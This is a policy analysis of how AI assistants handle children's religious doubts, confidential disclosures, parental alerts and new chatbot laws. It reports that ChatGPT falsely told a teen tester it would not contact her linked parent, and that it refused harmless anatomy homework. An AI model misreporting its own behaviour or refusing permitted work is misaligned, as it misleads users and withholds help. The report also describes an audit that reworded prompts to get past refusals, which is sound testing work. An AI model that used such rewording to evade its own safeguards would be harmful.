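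Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of inventing a "constitutional right to avoid exposure to subtle themes" that parents dislike (Good Morning America). She reprinted one of the books, *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, in full so that readers could judge how threatening it was. She argued that exposure to other people's beliefs does not stop anyone from practising their own, and predicted chaos if schools had to give notice of every story that might offend a family's religion (Religion News Service).

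Like the Court's earlier rulings on parents' rights, *Mahmoud* does not bind a private assistant. It applies when the government requires children to take part in such instruction, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with parents who objected to kids' books*. But if a public school made pupils use an assistant in class and the assistant discussed gender or faith, parents could ask the school to excuse their children, and the school, not the company, would have to answer them. *Mahmoud* also offers little guidance on Message 4, because the case concerned young children who, as far as the Court knew, did not disagree with their parents' beliefs.

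### Where doubt is dangerous

Some children who ask this question risk much more than an argument at home. Pew Research Center counted 79 countries with laws against blasphemy in 2019 and 22 with laws against apostasy, which means abandoning a religion. The penalties range from fines to death. Even in its statement on the Convention's adoption article, Kuwait declares that it "strictly bans abandoning the Islamic religion".

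Minors can be punished under blasphemy laws. In 2020 an Islamic court in Kano, Nigeria, sentenced a 13-year-old boy, Omar Farouq, to ten years in prison for remarks about God during an argument with a friend. A higher court overturned the conviction five months later. Someone had to hear and report his remarks, but an assistant's chat history on a shared phone could give a relative or a police officer written evidence of similar remarks.

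In Malaysia, the risk depends on whether the boy is Muslim. State Islamic laws generally require even an adult who wants to leave Islam to ask an Islamic court for permission, which it seldom gives. Some states punish the attempt or detain the person for religious counselling. In Kuala Lumpur, it is an offence for a Muslim male past puberty to miss Friday prayers three weeks in a row without a valid excuse.

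Other laws punish the person who does the converting. Several Indian states forbid conversion by force, fraud or inducement and set heavier sentences when the convert is a minor. The Malaysian state of Selangor makes it an offence to expose a Muslim under 18 to the influence of another religion. A prosecutor would struggle to apply the Selangor law to an assistant answering a boy's own question about Christianity, but a company should not rule it out. It is less clear whether arguments for having no religion would count as the influence of another religion.

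Children can be in danger from their families even in countries where the law poses no threat to them. In a consultation response published by the Norwegian government, Norway's ombudsman for children reported receiving accounts of physical, psychological and sexual violence in some closed religious communities. The ombudsman also wrote that religion is an important part of life for many children, and wanted the law to help them practise it.

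### Explaining, discussing and persuading

When a child brings up religion, an assistant can explain the law, discuss belief, or try to persuade. It explains the law when it tells a German girl that she has been free to choose her religion since she was 14. It discusses belief when she asks why some people stop believing in God and it gives their reasons and believers' replies. It tries to persuade her when it says that her parents are wrong and she should stop going to church, or that she will regret losing her faith.

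It can be hard to tell discussion from persuasion. An assistant that gives six arguments against God and one in favour has taken a side, even if every sentence is true. One useful check is to imagine the opposite case, such as a boy from an atheist family who wants to start praying at a mosque. If the assistant would urge that boy to slow down and talk to his parents, but would congratulate the boy in Message 4 on thinking for himself, it is persuading at least one of them.

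The case for deferring to parents is strongest when an assistant would try to persuade a child to change his beliefs. Justice Alito wrote that the US Supreme Court had long recognised parents' right to direct their children's religious upbringing (The 19th (2025)), and the idea is much older than the Court. Parents who believe that their son's soul is at stake cannot treat his religion as optional. No child grows up without some view of the world, so if parents do not pass on their beliefs, someone else will pass on theirs. Small religious minorities in particular survive only if they can teach their children. A company in California doesn't know the boy, won't be there when he is lonely at 30, and isn't accountable to anyone in his community. Some parents would even want the assistant to refer every religious question to them.

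Supporters of the child's access to information answer that a right to choose a religion at 14 is of little use to someone who is not allowed to read about the alternatives at 13. Article 13 of the Convention gives children the right to seek information, and philosophers add that a child has a right to an open future. If a boy has already lost his faith, an assistant did not cause that by telling him the law. Children whose families would punish them for doubting are also the least able to ask their parents.

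An assistant can accept most of both arguments. It should not try to change what a child believes, in either direction, but parents' authority over upbringing does not require anyone to hide from a 15-year-old what the law says about him. The two sides' real disagreement is about discussing religion with a child. An assistant that explains what different people believe, at a level that suits the child's age, does about what an encyclopedia does. Strict parents may object to both, and they can use the company's parental controls or take the phone away.

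### What to tell the boy

| Place | Can his parents make him attend worship? | Can he leave the religion at 15? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No law sets an age for refusing; they must give his wishes more weight as he matures, and may not use force | Not formally on his own; his guardians and he must both agree |
| England | No fixed age; their authority weakens as he matures | No law stops him, but each religion has its own rules on membership |
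| Texas | Generally yes until 18, within the limits on abuse | He can believe what he likes, but his parents direct his religious training |
| Malaysia, not Muslim | Yes, though he commits no offence by staying at home | Not without his parents until 18 |
| Malaysia, Muslim | Yes, and the state may also punish him for missing Friday prayers | No; even an adult normally needs an Islamic court's approval |

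School worship may have separate rules. In England, parents can withdraw a child from the daily act of worship at a state school, but pupils can withdraw themselves only in the sixth form, after 16. A public school in Texas cannot make a student pray.

In Malaysia, the assistant can give both rules without asking the boy's religion, as it can for the pupil in Message 3. It should also warn him that other people may be able to read the conversation, and that posting his doubts online could get him into serious trouble if he is Muslim. It is better to keep this warning short and put it near the start of the reply, before he writes more than he should.

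In all four places, the assistant should ask how his parents would react if they knew. If they would only be sad or cross, as many would, he might tell them he has doubts or ask to attend less often before he refuses outright. If he expects violence, or thinks they would throw him out or send him abroad, the assistant should not encourage him to tell them. It can help him think of an adult he trusts and give him the same helplines as the girl in Message 2. He may decide to keep attending for now, and the assistant shouldn't suggest that this is cowardly.

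His father may write to the same assistant the next day and ask how to bring his son back to the faith. He deserves help too, and the assistant can suggest that he ask the boy what changed, explain why he values the religion himself, and invite his son to the parts the boy still enjoys. If the father asks for help frightening his son into going, the assistant should refuse, and in Germany or Austria it can add that the choice is now legally his son's.

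## When should an assistant tell parents or authorities what a child has said?

The 15-year-old in England who asked about the contraceptive pill can expect her doctor to keep the visit private. If she and her mother have linked their ChatGPT accounts and she tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, her mother may receive a message about it. English judges set the rule for doctors about forty years ago. OpenAI and Meta wrote the rules for their assistants themselves, mostly since September 2025, and apply much the same rules in countries whose laws differ on what a parent is entitled to know.

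### Where a child may confide

Victoria Gillick, a Catholic mother of ten, objected to government guidance that let doctors prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman wrote that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child understands enough to make up their own mind on the matter. The test therefore depends on the decision as well as the child. A 13-year-old may understand enough to agree to a vaccination but not to heart surgery.

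Doctors still use the conditions Lord Fraser set for giving a girl contraception without telling her parents. She must understand the advice, and the doctor must have failed to persuade her to tell them. She must be likely to have sex with or without contraception, and her health must be likely to suffer without it. The treatment must also be in her best interests. So even under the leading case for confidentiality, the doctor must first try to involve the parents. A doctor may also break confidentiality if the girl or someone else is at risk of serious harm.

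*Gillick* concerns doctors and, by extension, other professionals who owe a child a duty of confidence, but it places no such duty on an AI company. An assistant would also struggle to apply its test, because it can't question a child face to face as a doctor can and has only a few typed sentences and an age that may be false.

European data protection law has a narrower rule. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an online service that relies on consent to use a child's data needs a parent's consent if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Recital 38 says this consent should not be necessary for "preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child". A helpline can therefore talk to an 11-year-old without asking her father. But the recital doesn't require the helpline to keep what she says from him, and recitals only guide how the binding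 articles are interpreted. A general-purpose assistant that helps with both algebra and grief is also hard to describe as a counselling service.

In *General Comment No. 25* (2021), on the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and in line with the child's evolving capacities. It warns that careless monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive, and it opposes surveillance that is routine, indiscriminate or secret. A suicide alert that the teenager knows about probably meets this standard, but a father reading everything his 16-year-old writes probably doesn't.

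### *Mirabelli v. Bonta*

American law has moved in parents' favour. California's policies, as the state's education department explained them, kept schools from telling parents about a pupil's new name or pronouns unless the pupil agreed. Two teachers sued in 2023 and several parents joined them, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026).

The opinion describes a couple it calls John and Jane Poe. Their daughter's school used a male name and pronouns for her in seventh grade, and nobody mentioned it at parent-teacher meetings. At the start of eighth grade she attempted suicide. Her parents learned from a doctor at the hospital that she had gender dysphoria and had been living as a boy at school.

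In December 2025 federal judge Roger Benitez ordered schools to stop misleading parents about such changes and to follow parents' instructions on names and pronouns. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused his order two weeks later. Walsh (2026), in *Appeals Court Blocks Ruling Bolstering Parental Rights Over Gender Identity*, reports that the judges found it too sweeping, partly because the state did not forbid disclosure in every case. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court lifted the pause for parents who object to the policies, but not for the teachers, so Benitez's order protects those parents while the appeal continues.

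The majority thought the policies probably violated the religious freedom of parents who believe that sex is fixed, and intruded on it more than the storybooks in *Mahmoud* had. It thought they probably also violated the right of all parents, religious or not, to direct a child's upbringing. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Parham*, the 1979 case about mental hospitals, to hold that this right includes not being shut out of decisions about a child's mental health. California had argued that its policies kept pupils safe. The majority answered that the state could withhold the information only from parents "who would engage in abuse", and could still enforce its child-abuse laws.

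Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented mainly over procedure. She accepted that parents have such rights and that California "could have crossed the constitutional line". But she objected to deciding a new and difficult question in a few weeks, without oral argument, when a nearly identical case from Massachusetts was already waiting. She also contrasted the ruling with *Skrmetti*, in which the Court had declined even to hear the parental-rights argument of parents who wanted treatment for their children. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied that the order was only a preliminary assessment, and that the parents could lose years of involvement in their children's care if they had to wait for a final decision.

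The order leaves open who decides which parents are abusive. Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, asks whether a pupil's own fear is enough or whether the state needs objective evidence. He adds that one state might call it abuse to refuse a child's pronouns, and another to accept them. California asked the Ninth Circuit to add an exception for abuse to Benitez's order, but the court told the state to go back to him, according to *9th Circuit Rejects California’s Attempt to Narrow Supreme Court’s Parental Rights Ruling* by the Thomas More Society, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. Fox News reports that the judges acknowledged the state had raised "important concerns".

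It is also unclear whether a school must volunteer the information or only answer truthfully when asked. In June the Ninth Circuit held that parents have "an affirmative constitutional right" to be told, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California law that forbids ‘forced outing’ of trans students blocked* (2026). Ruling in a case brought by the city of Huntington Beach, it blocked key parts of AB 1955, a 2024 state law against compulsory disclosure. Education Week (2026) notes that this law was not specifically at issue in *Mirabelli*, although some reports, including Whitehurst's *Supreme Court blocks law against schools outing transgender students to their parents* (2026), had said that the March order already blocked it. The Thomas More Society says the June injunction was for seven parents, so its effect on other families is uncertain. In September a judge allowed the Chino Valley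 school district to tell parents who ask, but kept a block on its policy of notifying parents automatically (LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student’s gender identity* (2026)).

The order's influence has spread anyway. K-12 Dive reports that another appeals court cited the order in April when letting parents seek damages from a Pennsylvania school district, and that the Justice Department is investigating districts in California and Illinois. The Supreme Court has since declined at least three chances to hear full argument and settle the question.

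Like the Court's other rulings on parents' rights, *Mirabelli* binds the state, including public schools, but not AI companies. If the Poes' daughter had confided in ChatGPT instead of her teachers, the ruling would not have given her parents a claim against OpenAI or stopped OpenAI from telling them. This changes if a public school provides the assistant and school staff can read the chats, because the ruling still binds them as school employees.

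### Who must report abuse

Telling the authorities about abuse is less controversial than telling parents about gender, but the duties differ just as much.

| Place | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Is an AI company covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Staff in schools, health care, social services and private businesses whose work concerns children; others are only encouraged to | Knowledge or suspicion of harm to a child | Probably not for a general-purpose assistant; more likely for a product made for children |
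| England | No general duty on the public; teachers, doctors and social workers follow official guidance and professional rules | Concern about significant harm, actual or likely | No general duty to report a beating |
| Texas | Everyone, with extra rules for professionals who work with children | Reasonable cause to believe that abuse or neglect has harmed a child | Possibly, once a human reviewer has read the message |
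| Malaysia | Doctors, relatives and paid carers; anyone, for sexual offences against children | For the first group, reasonable grounds to believe that ill-treatment has injured a child | Probably not for a beating; possibly for a sexual offence |

England has been moving towards a legal duty to report abuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included such a duty for people who work with children, but only for sexual abuse. US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse images and some other sexual offences against children to a national clearing house. Neither duty covers a girl's account of being hit with a belt.

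These laws assume that a person knows something. If only software has processed the girl's message, it is hard to say that anyone has "reasonable cause to believe" her. Once the company passes the message to a human reviewer, a person does know. This gives a cautious company a reason to avoid human review, although review makes mistakes less likely. The reviewer may also work in another country. The Texas duty applies to any "person", but Texas would find it hard to prosecute a contractor abroad for staying silent.

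### How parental alerts work

OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent's account is linked to the teenager's. Either of them can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. Teenagers can remove the link, but the parent is then notified, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. A teenager without a linked parent still gets the other protections for under-18s, but nobody at home receives alerts.

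Software then looks for signs of danger in the conversations. The alerts to parents first covered suicide and self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI began notifying parents when it closes a teenager's account over threats or acts of violence (Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August it extended the alerts to eating disorders, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version for users aged 13 to 17.

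When OpenAI introduced the alerts in September 2025, it said a small team of trained people would review what the software flagged before anyone contacted a parent. Its August 2026 announcement does not mention reviewers. The parent gets an email, text message or phone notification that names the child and the kind of danger. OpenAI says it limits what it shares.

In 2025 OpenAI said that it would first try to reach the parents of a suicidal teenager, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. It also faced criticism for not informing the police when it banned the account of the suspect in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

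Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* describes a separate AI system that looks for references to suicide or self-harm, including subtle ones, in teenagers' chats with Meta AI. A person checks every flagged chat before Meta alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent, accepting that some alerts will prove unnecessary. Parents also receive expert advice on how to talk to their child.

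Meta launched these alerts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026. At launch they covered families in England and Texas, but not in Sweden or Malaysia. OpenAI's announcement does not list countries. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seems about to attempt suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year.

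Human review matters because serious danger is rare, so even accurate software can raise more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 500 of them are at serious risk in a given month. Software that catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 450 correct alerts and 995 false ones. Without a reviewer, more than two-thirds of the alerts would frighten a family for no reason. Each wrongly flagged teenager would also learn that the assistant may report an innocent remark.

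### What the tests found

In January 2026, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published an audit of ChatGPT's alerts to parents, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*. They used another AI model to write questions in a child's voice and reworded them up to 15 times to get past ChatGPT's refusals. Human testers then typed selected questions into a child's account and watched the linked parent's inbox.

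No sessions involving invasion of privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware produced an alert, which left only three of the seven risk areas with any. Physical harm produced alerts most often, while pornography and health questions sometimes did. When a child who had felt sad for weeks asked about antidepressants, an alert followed after 12 minutes, but a request for help finding where another child lived produced none.

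OpenAI had never promised alerts about fraud or malware, so the four zeros are not necessarily failures. But a parent who receives no alerts can't conclude that their child hasn't asked about those subjects. ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, such as anatomy homework. A model generated the questions, so the results might differ with real children's spelling, slang and hints.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the larger test, came in October. It covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the August launch and half from after, and rates the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s. In one experiment, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent's account received an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within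 an hour.

Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce four alerts in all. Before the launch, a 13-year-old's account produced one alert three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after it. After the launch, another 13-year-old's account produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 792 of the prompts on these two accounts warranted crisis help. One alert can cover a long conversation, so dividing four by 792 doesn't give a detection rate. But no further alerts came as the conversations continued, and the alerts after the launch didn't show when the worrying conversation had taken place.

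OpenAI objected that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*). OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after seeing the draft report, so parents would not have known about it either. Common Sense Media stood by its findings and replied that some of the accounts that sent no alerts had been linked for longer than three hours, though it did not say how many. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* gives the same account of the dispute.

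The objection most weakens Common Sense Media's conclusion that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages rather than on how serious a single message is. The accounts with a long history had presumably also been linked for longer, so the test cannot fully separate the effect of history from the effect of time since linking. The three-hour rule might explain a delay of three hours in sending an alert, but not one of three days.

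The quality of the replies matters more when no alert goes out. On 201 prompts that called for crisis help, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not be the cause. Neither side is neutral. Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California statute that will require parental alerts from July 2027, and the institute that ran the test gets some of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

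ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although her account was linked to a parent's and parental alerts were on. A teenager who believes this may say things she would otherwise have kept to herself, and her parents may then hear about them.

### How much parents should hear

Parents and experts disagree about when companies should alert parents. In the main study of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Mohi and colleagues (2025) showed eight American parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real conversations between young people and characters on the platform Character.ai. The experts mostly wanted companies to contact parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, repeated self-harm or a concrete plan. The parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters.

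Parents and experts also judged risk differently. Parents often wanted to be told after a single mention of self-harm, while experts looked at whether the subject came back or got worse. Experts also argued that teenagers reveal more when adults aren't constantly watching, which gives adults more chances to help. Parents felt directly responsible if something went wrong, and most lacked the clinical training to judge what was urgent.

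Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar desire for information in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. They interviewed 24 parents about 12 invented exchanges, and most of the parents wanted an immediate alert when a child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. Both studies are small and American, and the researchers didn't ask teenagers what they would stop saying if the alerts became broader.

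The experts have the better case on ordinary sensitive topics. If an assistant alerts parents to every question about sex, their child will soon ask a different chatbot. In a crisis, though, the parents' instinct is safer. If a teenager describes a plan to die tonight, the assistant should act immediately rather than wait for a pattern.

### When the parent is the danger

One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers, Amara, is 14 and lives with an abusive father; her mother is dead. During the test she asked for a plan to end her life, and one of the testers' messages warned that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The test counts the lack of a parental alert as a failure, but the alert would have gone to a linked parent, and her father is her only living parent.

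Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Meta's makes an exception for cases where the parent is the danger. Meta's rule is to alert the parent in ambiguous cases, which suits a worried family but could be disastrous for Amara. OpenAI's principles for under-18s tell the model not to help a minor hide symptoms from a "trusted caregiver". The word "trusted" could exclude a parent like Amara's, but the principles govern what the model writes, not whom the company alerts.

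Laws already govern when some other services must tell parents about a child. Washington state requires licensed shelters to tell parents within 72 hours where a runaway child is, unless they have a compelling reason not to, such as a risk of abuse. A 2023 change extended this exception to children who seek gender-related or reproductive care. For a child seeking gender-related care, the shelter contacts a state agency, which must try to reach the parents and offer the family help. Parents who object say the law lures children away from home, while the state says no shelter has reported such a case. The US Supreme Court is due to hear argument on 7 December 2026 on whether those parents may sue (CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear parental rights dispute involving Washington notification laws*).

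An AI company could copy the idea of a second recipient by letting the teenager name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, when a family links accounts. If a reviewer saw signs that the parent was violent, the alert would go to the named adult instead, or to the emergency services if the child's life was in danger. Some teenagers would falsely accuse a parent to stop an alert, but they would gain little, since another adult would still hear about the danger.

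Authorities are not always safe recipients either. The ACLU of Southern California's *Mirabelli SCOTUS Per Curiam Opinion FAQ* argues that relying on abuse reports and foster care causes transgender children serious further harm. A boy in Malaysia who has lost his Muslim faith could face an inquiry into his beliefs if a company sent the police his whole conversation. Any alert should therefore describe the danger and its urgency, but omit anything about religion, sexuality or gender unless a rescuer needs to know it.

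### Message 2: the belt

The 14-year-old whose father hit her with a belt has not mentioned suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, so her message alone should not trigger a parental alert from either company. That is the right outcome, even if neither company designed its rules for cases like hers.

The answer changes if the girl adds that she wants to die. The software may then flag the conversation, and the linked account may be her father's. A reviewer who reads only the flagged sentence could send him the alert, so the reviewer needs to see the earlier messages too. The company should not tell her father, and should tell her mother only if the girl trusts her.

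It is harder to decide whether the company should report the father without her agreement. A report might stop the next beating, and a child can be too frightened to ask for help. But the company knows little about her, and the address it holds may come from her father's payment card. If police go to that address, he may answer the door, and they may leave her with him. If she learns that the assistant reported him, she may never confide in it again.

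A sensible rule is to contact the emergency services when she describes a serious injury, a threat to her life or ongoing violence, and otherwise to help her make the report herself. European data protection law permits this urgent disclosure because it lets a company use personal data to protect someone's life. In Texas, a reviewer may have to go further and report any abuse they have reasonable cause to believe has happened. Whether the belt counts as abuse there depends partly on whether it injured her, so the reviewer needs to see her answer when the assistant asks if she is hurt.

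If a child asks whether the assistant will tell her father, it should explain what the company's system does, including that staff may read the conversation and may call for help if her life is in danger.

### Message 3: the new name

The 15-year-old pupil who wants to use a new name at school has described no danger, so an AI company should not tell the parents. No law in Sweden, England, Texas or Malaysia specifically requires it to, and neither OpenAI nor Meta lists gender among the subjects of its alerts.

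The Poes would have a serious objection, since they learned about their daughter's life at school from a hospital, and any parent would want to hear sooner. But their complaint was about a school that used her new name every day and kept it from them. An assistant that answers a question about names has not taken charge of the child in that way. Their daughter also needed somebody to notice that she was suicidal, and an alert to her parents about that need not have mentioned her gender.

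Some parents would still want to know about the name itself, and they can ask their child. If the company told parents automatically, it would also tell those who would throw the pupil out, because it can't distinguish them from those who would help.

The assistant should tell the pupil plainly what the school may do. In Texas, the parents can read anything the school writes down about the request. In England, official guidance generally expects schools to involve parents unless that would put the child at risk. In Sweden and Malaysia, the pupil should ask about the school's practice before revealing anything. The assistant can help the pupil work out which parent might take the news better and what to say, without insisting that the pupil tell either of them. If the pupil expects violence, the assistant should suggest talking to a safe adult before asking the school for anything.

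The mother may ask her own assistant whether her child has said anything about gender. The assistant should have no access to the child's conversations, and it can truthfully tell her so. It can then help her start a conversation that her child might be willing to have.

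## Can one product obey all the new chatbot laws?

Until recently, OpenAI and Meta could decide for themselves when to alert a parent, how warmly an assistant talks to a child and what it remembers about them. Legislators now make some of those decisions. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) counts 464 US state bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care, and other countries have written their own rules.

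One product can obey nearly all of these rules if its settings vary by place. If it used the same settings everywhere, it would give children much less help, and on some points nobody could say which setting was the strictest.

### California and New York

California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition can apply even if a company doesn't market its product as a companion. According to law-firm commentary on Mondaq (2026), it will probably cover some general-purpose assistants. Every operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also tell them that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break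 every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, arguing in a message reproduced by the California Legislature that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". He signed its successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody alerted his parents (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times.

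*SB 1119* (full text at GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Phones and app stores will pass the user's age bracket to the assistant. Most protections start on 1 July 2027. A child may then use the assistant for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, without notifications or memory of earlier conversations, unless a parent with a linked account changes those settings. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the assistant from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, praising the child excessively, or trying to diagnose or treat an illness.

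An earlier draft would have required a message to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. When a company finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, the final text lets the company choose between alerting a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The duty to alert does not apply if the message would put the child at risk of serious harm. That exception, which is missing from the rules OpenAI and Meta have published, would protect a girl like Amara, the invented 14-year-old with an abusive father. But once the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent "if practicable", and this duty has no exception for a dangerous parent.

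Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements take effect. The duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service stays in force throughout.

The ban on encouraging secrets that is relevant to the pupil in Message 3 comes from New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots. With a minor, the assistant may not flatter, offer personal opinions, imply a relationship, or ask unprompted questions about feelings that go beyond what the user asked. The statute does not let parents switch these limits off.

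Some of the terms are vague. If a boy asks whether his poem is any good and the chatbot says yes, that could be an honest opinion or flattery. In the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

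### Rules in other countries

Article 8 of the GDPR, on parental consent to the use of a child's data, is the European rule that most affects sign-up. The default age below which a parent must consent is 16, which a member state may lower to 13 (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026, *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*). Sweden chose 13, Spain 14, France 15 and Germany 16, and the United Kingdom kept its age of 13 after leaving the EU. A company that relies on a legal ground other than consent, such as its contract with the user, may not need a parent's consent. Article 8 does not give parents a right to read their child's conversations.

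Italy went further in 2025 by requiring children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI, whatever legal basis the company has for processing their data. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

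The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography and some other harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, has confirmed that the Act applies to chatbots but concedes that how they should comply is not settled, according to *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. An assistant that neither searches the web nor lets users share content may escape many of the duties. In February 2026 the government promised to close that gap.

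Australian industry codes, in force since March 2026, require companies to keep companion chatbots from giving minors sexual content or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Brazil's law, also in force since March 2026, covers any online product that minors are likely to use. It requires parental supervision tools and, for material unsuitable for minors, proof of age beyond the user's own word.

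China's internet regulator published the most intrusive rules as a draft in December 2025. A minor would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. If a user said they planned to kill themselves, the company's staff would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so these rules would mainly affect Chinese companies.

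### Three bills in Congress

The United States already has one federal rule on children's data. Online services must get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children that young or its operators know the user is one. Three bills would add rules about chatbots, but Congress has not passed any of them.

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would ban minors from AI companions and make companies verify that users of these products are adults. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. As amended, the bill defines a companion partly as a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and takes part in "emotional disclosures from the user", so an ordinary assistant that comforts a tearful 15-year-old might qualify. The bill would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well.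 *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticizes the bill for leaving this patchwork of state rules in place.

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would let parents decide instead. As introduced, it would require a family account for a child under 13 and a parent's consent for a teenager. A parent with a family account could read every conversation and choose how long the assistant remembers what the child wrote. The bill does not require age verification. It would override only state laws that conflict with it, and states could still protect children more strongly. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved an amended version. According to the committee's announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from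 materially assisting suicide.

The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a wider package on online safety, on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). One of its rules would stop chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals. Whether the act should override state child-protection laws is still in dispute. Broadband Breakfast quotes a senator who called the House version "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. A coalition of 45 attorneys general prefers the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would keep stronger state laws, according to NewsBreak's *California Attorney General Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee approved that bill on 5 August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*,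 2026).

All these bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, after which Democrats will control both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that one Democrat is rewriting a broader AI bill to override only weaker state laws. A company therefore cannot count on Congress to replace the state rules with a single national one.

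### The duties side by side

| Duty | California (mostly from July 2027) | New York (from January 2027) | GUARD and CHATBOT bills | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Determine age, or treat everyone as a child | Reasonable check; the user's word counts only if they say they are a minor | GUARD: yes, for companions. CHATBOT: no | UK, Australia and Brazil, for sexual or other harmful material |
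| Parental consent | Not needed to use the assistant | None | CHATBOT: under 18 | GDPR: under 13 to 16, if consent is the legal ground. Italy: under 14 |
| Parental controls | Time, memory and notifications; can block access under 16 | None | CHATBOT: also the full record of conversations | Brazil; China's draft |
| Alerts | Linked parent or direct crisis line if the threat is imminent; parent after serious self-harm | None | CHATBOT: when a child tries to get round the controls | China's draft: guardian, if a user threatens suicide |
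| Crisis referral | Yes, for all users | Yes, for companions, under a 2025 law | Not in GUARD, nor in CHATBOT as introduced | China's draft: staff take over |
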